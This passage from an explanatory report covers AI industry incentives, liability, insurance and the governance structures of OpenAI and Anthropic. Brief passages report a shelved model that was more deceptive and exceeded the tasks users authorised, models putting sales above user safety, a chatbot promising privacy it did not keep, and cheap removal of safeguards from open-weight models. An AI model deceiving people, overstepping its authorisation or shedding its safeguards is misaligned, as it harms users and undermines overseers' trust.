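Competition thus pushes these businesses toward safety, whereas in the race models it pushed developers away from it. This is because a careless business in Tsoy's model suffers the loss itself and its rivals gain customers, while a catastrophe in a race to build dangerous AI hits everyone.

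The provider has a weaker incentive because it has already paid for its safety training by the time it negotiates fees, and each business pays only part of what it gains from the safer model. If the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription, it keeps half the gain. If the value of its data also grows with the square root of the amount, it buys only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profits, given how the businesses respond. With five businesses and a similarity of 0.5, this falls to 18% if the provider charges by use, as Anthropic mostly does. All the businesses would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but they bargain one at a time.

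This shortfall doesn't always make the final product less safe. As long as the businesses buy some data themselves, they make up the difference, and the main loss is that each pays for data the provider could have bought once. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much that the businesses buy none. Safety then depends on the provider alone, which may invest more or less than the industry would choose. Weak bargaining power lowers its investment, while rivalry among its customers raises it, because each will pay more for a safer model.

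Regulators could set a minimum safety standard for the finished products or for the provider's AI model, raise fines, or subsidise safety training. None of these lowers total safety investment in Tsoy's economic model, although in an earlier one with only one business, weak rules could backfire. A standard for finished products has no effect if it is below what businesses already choose, while a very strict one may make them abandon the AI model. A subsidy to the provider avoids that problem but costs public money, though a tax on the companies that benefit could cover some of it.

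Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and a single provider. Real developers also compete with each other and with open-weight models, so they could lose customers by selling an unsafe model. More importantly, the analysis leaves out catastrophes, and its measure of market welfare excludes harm to customers that costs the businesses nothing.

### When users can't judge the harm

Often a business buys a model and other people rely on its answers. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found that, in simulated conversations, commercial instructions can lead models to put sales above users' safety. Even people who choose and pay for a product themselves may not be able to tell whether it is harming them.

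Character.AI ran a chatbot service with many young users. Users could tell at once whether a chatbot was entertaining, but a lonely teenager is badly placed to judge how months of such conversations will affect them. Users also had no way to check some promises. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a chatbot posing as a therapist told testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay private. By November 2026, the company was offering users' private conversations among the assets in its bankruptcy sale.

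Several families sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the company's two founders (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026), agreed in principle to settle suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). A settlement ends a case before a court decides whether the product caused the harm, so it gives other developers little guidance on what the law requires.

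Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The accounts suggest that high costs and low revenue, rather than lawsuits over a harmful product, bankrupted the company. It spent $10 million a month on compute in 2025, and its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from the chief executive's court declaration reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company told the court that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

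The case is weak evidence that harming users is profitable, because the company never made a profit. But it shows that users and investors can support a product for years while serious complaints build up.

The usual remedy is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one causes. It leaves the company in private hands but gives the company a reason to look for dangers that users can't see. Liability works slowly, because families have to suffer a loss, find a lawyer and prove what caused it. It also works only if the company can pay. At auction, the winning bidder offered just over $32 million for Character.AI's platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Together, the offers were about 5% of the $1 billion investors had valued the company at in 2023. Anyone with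 a later claim would compete with the company's other creditors for what remains.

Rules requiring age checks or safety tests before release can prevent harm. Regulators had pressed Character.AI for age checks. But someone has to foresee the danger and write a workable rule, whereas a court can respond to a harm that nobody expected.

### When other people bear the harm

Bengio and colleagues document criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. These buyers may be happy with the product, and their victims aren't customers who could take their money elsewhere. The victims may not even know which model was used, which makes it hard to sue. Bengio and colleagues also note that there is limited systematic data on how common and serious these harms are, so regulators have trouble setting a fair penalty.

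For catastrophes, the main difficulty is whether the developer can pay. An ordinary lawsuit might bankrupt a small start-up, but Anthropic has enough cash to survive one. The damage from a large enough accident, however, could exceed any company's assets. Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

Suppose a company with $50 billion of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 billion of harm to outsiders. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would halve that chance.

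| Who is counting | Expected loss without the safeguard | Saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| The company, without insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| The company, fully insured at a fair price | $5 billion in premiums | $2.5 billion |

Without insurance, the company declines the safeguard because it can't lose more than it owns. If the law requires it to insure against the whole loss, and the insurer charges careful companies less, the safeguard pays for itself. But if the insurer can't verify whether the company has installed the safeguard, the premium stays at $5 billion either way, so the company saves nothing by installing it. Insurance has then made the company less careful, which economists call moral hazard.

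*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, refuse to cover it unless it follows a safety code, and leave it to pay part of any loss. They sometimes fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. They have also failed to reduce harm, by setting premiums too low in order to win business or by rewarding companies for superficial compliance and hiding information.

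Trout sees little need for insurers to police small accidents or those that hurt customers, since liability and lost sales already give developers reason to prevent them. Insurers could do more about catastrophes that hurt outsiders. He proposes a narrow legal mandate for frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' accidents and have a reason to monitor the others. The mutual would also gain from safety research that helps every member, which a single developer has too little reason to fund. The mandate would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns.

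Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund his research. The proposal's strength is that it deals directly with companies that can't pay for the harm they might do. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to calculate premiums from, and a mutual made up of a few AI companies may underestimate the risk because its members are optimistic about their own safety. The mutual also needs enough money to pay claims. If one accident could bankrupt it, its losses are limited in the same way that made the company careless. Insurance also can't compensate victims if an accident kills everyone.

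### Setting compute aside for safety research

A regulator that can't measure safety well can still require companies to spend resources on it. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's restriction on competing activities, because it keeps more profitable work from taking all of a company's attention.

The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies where the extra compute should come from. It uses the same takeoff scenario and starting compute shares as Gan's race model, but with one regulated company.

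Taking compute from customers keeps better models on schedule but gives customers less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models and for any compute freed when that research is finished.

The better source therefore depends on what happens to that compute. If customers can use all of it at once, they lose a lot from delay, and Gan finds that the compute for extra safety research should come from their share. If the chips are poorly suited to serving customers, they lose less from delay, and the compute should come from capability research. The answer also depends on how compute is divided at the start. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55% in Gan's scenario. With so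 much going to research, a cut there causes less delay, and capability research is the better source in both cases.

In the main calculation, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use. Spending a larger share of the safety compute early works best, because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a scenario with lower initial risk. These figures depend on the same kind of assumptions as the race model's.

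A fixed share would be simple to write into law, and Gan finds that little is lost by choosing one before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capability. Such overlap is likely to be common. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can improve both safety and capability, and a company could count the whole project toward its safety quota.

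Inspectors would struggle to prevent this. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but can't easily tell what the research is for. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. A law enforcing that pledge would have guaranteed compute, but not useful findings. A company could meet the quota while assigning its best researchers to other work, so the multitask problem would recur within the safety budget. It would help more to have outside evaluators with access to the company judge the research itself than to measure how much compute it used.

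### When those who would benefit can't pay

Companies neglect some uses of AI because the people who need them have little money. For example, a disease that mainly affects poor farmers attracts less research than a milder one among rich office workers. Languages with little digital text have a similar problem if their speakers are poor.

In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%, according to Bengio and colleagues. That gap has many causes, including poor internet access, and it doesn't show that developers neglect those regions. But low use means low revenue, which gives a company less reason to collect local data or test its model on local problems.

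Governments can create the missing demand. Take again the hypothetical antibiotics model, which costs $100 million to build but earns its maker only $50 million. If success is certain, a prize of just over $50 million makes the project worthwhile for a company. If the chance of success is only 50%, the company needs a prize of at least $150 million:

- 50% × ($50 million in sales + $150 million prize) = $100 million cost

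With a prize, the government pays nothing if the project fails, and it doesn't have to pick the best team in advance. But entrants have to find the $100 million themselves, which favours large companies over universities. They also need a larger prize if several teams may compete for it. A grant pays for the work up front, which suits a team without capital, but the public loses the money if the project fails.

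A prize also needs a definition of success. If the test for a language with few speakers is how well a model translates news articles, the winner may be useless to a nurse talking to a patient. A government can reduce this problem by paying for use instead of test scores. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation backed a $1.5 billion commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. Manufacturers received a higher price on early doses in return for a low price later, and they earned money only if countries ordered the vaccine. The first suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, already had vaccines at an advanced stage of development, so this is better evidence that such a commitment can increase supply than that it can start new research.

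Another difficulty with AI is that a government might promise to buy a specialised medical or language model, only for the next general model to do the same job better a year later. The public would then have paid for something it was about to get anyway. Money for local data, testing and trained staff is less likely to be wasted, because these would be useful with whichever model turned out to be best.

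### Do these remedies make ownership secondary?

These policies suggest that governments should change companies' incentives rather than their ownership. If companies had to cover the harm they cause, devote some compute to safety, and compete for public contracts on neglected problems, the pursuit of profit would lead them to do much of what a public developer is supposed to do. AI development would still benefit from private capital and fast decisions. A public laboratory would need many of the same rules, since public funding does not make a dangerous model safer.

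The main reply is that companies can influence the people who write the rules. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem now known as regulatory capture. A rule may be worth billions to one company and only a few dollars to each member of the public, so the company has far more reason to lobby. It also employs many of the experts a regulator needs, and may later offer the regulator's staff jobs.

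AI regulation is vulnerable to capture because companies write many of the practices that governments consider adopting. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Starting from the companies' documents may be sensible, since developers know their own models best, but captured regulators would probably do the same. A better test of capture is whether the final law requires anything costly that the companies had not already agreed to do.

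Capture weakens the case for relying on rules, but it doesn't show that public ownership is better. Companies that sell chips or services to a state laboratory could lobby its managers too, and a government that owns a developer has a reason to regulate it lightly. An insurance mandate might make capture somewhat harder, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to support stricter rules. An insurer controlled by the developers would not have the same effect if they all preferred weak rules.

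Holmstrom and Milgrom offer a more precise way to decide when ownership matters. They cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when part of the agents' performance is hard to measure. By analogy, a government can buy vaccine doses or a working translation service from a private company because it can specify what it wants and check what it gets. The case for salaried public researchers is stronger for open-ended work whose value nobody can put into a contract, such as looking for dangers that no test yet covers. But public ownership helps only if the incentives change with it. If ministers judged a state laboratory by its capability ranking, its staff would have the same reason as a company's to neglect everything else.

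## Whether a company can bind itself to a public mission

Founders who expect investors to push for profit can try to limit that pressure by writing a public purpose into the company's legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this before they raised most of their money. How much the purpose restrains a company depends on who can enforce it, and the public rarely can.

### Four legal devices

| Device | What it does | Who can enforce it | How it can end |
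|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A charity appoints the company's directors | State attorneys general | The charity gives up control, usually after regulators review the deal |
| Capped profit | Investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple, and the rest goes to the charity | The parties to the contract | The parties agree to drop it |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Normally a majority vote of shareholders |
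| Trust that elects directors | Trustees choose some or all of the board | At Anthropic, the company and some long-term stockholders | At Anthropic, a large supermajority can override the trustees |

In 2019, OpenAI introduced a profit cap that limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in. A cap that high has little effect until a company is enormously successful. An investor who has made 20 times their original stake still gains from each extra dollar of profit, so they have the same reason as any shareholder to press for more. The University of Michigan's early stake in OpenAI grew about 100-fold, so the cap might have mattered to some investors by now if OpenAI had kept it.

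Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation a lot of freedom. A court will usually accept their decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. Outsiders can't sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. Shareholders of a listed company can, if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% was about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies. Many funds could meet it, but a programmer who lost a job to Claude couldn't sue without owning that much stock. The status mostly protects directors who want to give up some profit for the mission, and does little to make reluctant directors do so.

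### How OpenAI became a public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a donor-funded nonprofit research laboratory. They said it could work for humanity because nobody expected a financial return. By 2019 it wanted far more compute than donors would pay for, so the nonprofit created a for-profit arm with capped returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, and the arm's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

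On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board didn't need investors' approval, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, and investors put pressure on the board. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about AI safety.

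The directors had all the legal power they needed and still lost, because an AI laboratory is worth very little without its staff.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, attached conditions before they agreed not to oppose the deal:

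- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

These terms are much stronger than those a public benefit corporation normally has. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that they also improve on earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which helps. But the foundation owns 26% of the company and has more to give away when the company earns more, so even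 a director who cares only about charity has a reason to want growth.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded the rival developer xAI, sued over OpenAI's change from charity to business. Former board members testified that Altman had misled them, but in May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk because he had missed the filing deadline. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

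The result points to a general problem with enforcing a mission in court. A company can drift from its mission over many financing rounds and contracts. Someone who sues early may have little harm to show, but waiting for clear evidence may mean suing too late. State attorneys general remain the main enforcers, and they have other charities to oversee.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders started with a company rather than a charity, so they had more freedom to design its controls. The company's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found that the original 2021 charter instead referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Directors could use either version to justify releasing a powerful model or holding it back, so the choice of directors matters more than the wording.

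Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
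| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The election of the other three directors is a general matter, so the founders control those seats even though they own far less than half of the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares but would still keep about $4 billion worth at the offer price of $83, so the pledge doesn't remove their interest in profit.

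If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026. By early October the trust had lost that majority because one of its four seats was vacant, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. Amodei, as chief executive, had the casting vote, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

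If the trustees now wanted Anthropic to delay a dangerous model, they couldn't order it to, because the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's S-1 (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them with people who agreed. The directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might work over several months, but it's a poor way to stop a release planned for next week. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement that managers refer such decisions to the board.

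Commentators disagree about who could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for keeping the details private and said the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Gioino's June 2026 headline described Anthropic's purpose as a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto".

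The October filing makes that headline misleading. The founders hold a majority of general votes, so public investors can't outvote them however many shares they buy. Employees have a separate share class for a few special matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them, and the share classes fit this reading. If it's right, the main check on the trust now comes from inside the company. Anthropic's staff would have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. Like OpenAI's staff, they own shares that could lose value if the trustees put safety first.

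Mowshowitz also concludes that the trust will run Anthropic after enough founders leave, which goes a little too far. The trust would still choose most of the board, but Class A holders would elect the other directors and decide general votes, and trustees would still have no authority over strategy.

He is more convincing when he says that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. The four trustees at the time of the filing were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Their appointees on the board in October included Reed Hastings of Netflix and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Such people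 may be very good at questioning managers, and someone without a career in AI may find it easier to say no. But they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic states on the cover page of its S-1 filing that its directors must balance investors' returns against other interests. Later in the filing, it warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as those in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

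Mills considers the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of stock market listings, while Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and what it would give up to reduce it. They disagree mostly because Mills compares the filing with a normal software company's, and Mowshowitz compares it with stronger statements Anthropic's leaders have made elsewhere.

The warnings aren't strong evidence for or against commitment. American companies list every risk they can think of because shareholders can sue over risks a company hid. But if Anthropic later gives up revenue for safety, the disclosure about balancing interests will make it hard for investors to argue that they weren't warned.

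Anthropic also gives investors a reason to think they won't have to choose between profit and the mission. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company's claim that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture. This is true of some work, but it can't be true of a decision to withhold a profitable model, and a mission guardian is only needed for such decisions.

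In October, Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board can choose to add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund is a subsidiary that Anthropic owns outright. It could do a great deal of good, such as by supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI. But it distributes profits after Anthropic has made them and doesn't limit how Anthropic makes them. It may also make fast growth feel like part of the mission, because the fund grows with the company.

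Anthropic has also begun to report on its progress annually, although Delaware requires a report only every two years. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* covers five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and ends with comments from the trust. The report gives critics something specific to check, but it is not an independent audit, because Anthropic defined the goals and assessed itself against them.

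### The case against mission guardians

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to be too weak, because a company that needs investors' money, its partners' chips and its founders' talent will find ways around a board that obstructs it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that this can happen but argue that guardians can also do too much.

Fried and Reiter argue that there is no good measure of benefit to society. Shareholders can reward directors for profit and replace them if it falls. Nobody can write a similar contract for benefiting humanity, and guardians who appoint their own successors answer to no one. These guardians may therefore misjudge what the mission requires and impose large costs on investors. They may even bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

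Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board of 11 directors. Nine of them chose one another and their successors, and had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled operations and finance and appointed the chief executive.

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disputes private for about 20 years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board decided to end sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell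 the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's.

Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's 2023 crisis in the same way. The directors put investors' money at risk by firing Altman, and he came back with a board that was less likely to challenge him. Some of the researchers most concerned about safety then left, in several cases to start competitors. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic avoided such a crisis partly because it had what they call a "kill switch", which let investors remove its guardians. The switch makes guardians more cautious but also more likely to do too little.

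They also conclude that regulators shouldn't expect guardians at one or two companies to protect the public much, because competitors without guardians will take up whatever profitable work those guardians refuse. A company that slows down alone in a race faces the same problem.

### Does the argument hold for all three companies?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and Novo Nordisk and Hershey, whose controlling foundations want much the same as investors do. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave out several stable companies. If safety and capability reinforced each other as much as Anthropic tells investors, its mission would conflict little with their interests, and it would belong in the same excluded group as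 Novo Nordisk.

Both companies whose investors couldn't remove the guardians had a breakdown. That is worrying, but two cases are consistent with a wide range of underlying risks. If half of all such arrangements eventually failed, there would be a one in four chance of both failing. The Ben & Jerry's board lasted about 21 years before its public conflict and OpenAI's for-profit arm less than five, which is roughly one breakdown for every 13 years of operation. At that rate, an arrangement would have almost an 80% chance of getting through its first three years, which is about how long Anthropic's trust has existed. The trust's record so far is therefore very weak evidence that a kill switch works.

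The details of the Ben & Jerry's case are also open to dispute. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the boycott announcement, according to Gioino. The boycott can't explain the whole fall, because Unilever also warned about rising costs that week, and investors disliked its attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business that winter. Fried and Reiter argue that the decision lay outside the company's historical mission, which covered areas such as sustainability and philanthropy and was supposed to be nonpartisan. But the mission statement also included a commitment to "eliminate injustices" in international communities, so the board's reading had some basis. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

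*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues the opposite, that the law gave Ben & Jerry's mission too little protection from its parent company. The two accounts describe mostly the same events. The board could challenge Unilever, but Unilever could prevail because it controlled the business. Similarly, OpenAI's directors could fire the chief executive but couldn't keep the staff. Both boards failed to get their way because their power was incomplete, which supports the usual criticism at least as well as the new one.

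OpenAI is a doubtful example of double trouble for another reason. If the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, as the independent review found, they may not have seen themselves as defending safety against profit. No one knows what would have happened if they had kept him, and some safety researchers might have left anyway as the company became more commercial.

Fried and Reiter are more convincing when they warn that a guardian's good intentions aren't enough. A board that uses a drastic power without the support of staff can leave its cause worse off. The 2025 conditions let OpenAI's safety committee hold back a single model, which is less drastic than firing the chief executive. Fried still doubts that the structure is stable. He told Gioino that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if the structure makes a stock market listing difficult.

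### When safety delays a product

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

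Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI revenue. The company earns about $4 billion a month, so if the model would have raised sales by 10%, each month of delay cost about $400 million. But the delay was short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since businesses that let AI agents handle their files and money won't pay for one that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

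The case is decent evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept a modest loss to meet a safety standard, but much weaker evidence that the legal structure made them do it. Under OpenAI's own rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so managers could have shelved the model without any pressure from the foundation. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that mainly endangered other people.

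### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts.

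Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company with valuable secrets has to enforce some limits, even on people with good motives, but it could also use those limits to discourage staff from telling evaluators about problems. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what the rules allow either.

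So the dismissals don't establish that revenue took priority over the mission, but they do show a gap in the legal devices, none of which gives employees a right to take concerns outside the company. A safety committee that can stop a release needs someone to tell it when a release is dangerous, and managers can fire the people best placed to do so.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Within weeks of the dismissals, both companies announced that they were admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic describes its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

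| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

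Anthropic's terms look better for finding problems that nobody expected, because people with broad access can follow up what they notice. But Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's agreements bring in more organisations with different skills, so one evaluator's blind spot matters less, though a problem could still fall outside the scope of all four agreements. OpenAI's right to redact confidential information may also be broader than Anthropic's, depending on what counts as confidential.

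Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The METR staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have to consider whether they will lose access if they write a harsh report. Their main power is to publish, which could embarrass managers, alert regulators and give Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee information from outside the company's own staff.

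Admitting evaluators costs little revenue, so it doesn't show how either company would behave if safety required a large sacrifice. Slowing down would cost more, and Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators unilaterally but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

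## What changes when models and findings are released openly

METR's staff can examine Anthropic's models because Anthropic gives them access. A developer that releases its work openly gives up control over who examines and uses it. How much outsiders gain depends on which parts the developer releases.

### What each part lets outsiders do

| What the developer releases | What outsiders can do | What they still can't do |
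|---|---|---|
| Findings, such as papers and proofs | Check the reasoning and use the ideas | Test claims about a model they can't run |
| Code | Rerun the method and look for mistakes | Train the same model without the data and compute |
| Training data | Look for private material, bias and leaked test questions | Run the model |
| Weights | Run the model, study its internals, adapt it, sell products based on it, or remove its safeguards | Find out what it learned from |

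Openly released findings vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check this attack by running the code, which recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme within hours. The other is a faster attack on a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher, and is much harder to check. A proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the computer proved the right theorem.

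Developers rarely release training data, and the exceptions are mostly university models such as Apertus. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without the data, outsiders can't rule out that a model scored well because its training data included the test questions.

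Weights are the most useful part of an open release for people whom companies neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. But people who want to do harm can use and modify the weights too. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, stripping the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model takes only a few thousand dollars of compute.

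### Bostrom's case for and against openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) whether more openness would be good for the world. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. His answer depended on how far ahead he looked.

The short-run argument has two premises, that openness speeds up AI and that faster AI is good. The first is easy to accept for existing work, because an algorithm doesn't run out when more people use it. For new work, Bostrom separates a rule that forces every developer to be open from one developer's decision to be open. A general rule reduces the profit from new ideas, so companies might invest less. They would still have some reason to invest, because copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and talented researchers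 prefer employers who let them publish. Openness also saves money on duplicated research and patent disputes. Bostrom couldn't tell which effects would be larger.

He was more confident that a single developer who opened up voluntarily would speed progress, because rivals would keep most of their reasons to invest. Even then, progress might not speed up, since free research might crowd out a larger amount of commercial research. On the second premise, he thought that in the short and medium run, the gains from faster AI in areas such as transport and health would probably outweigh the harm from weapons, surveillance and lost jobs.

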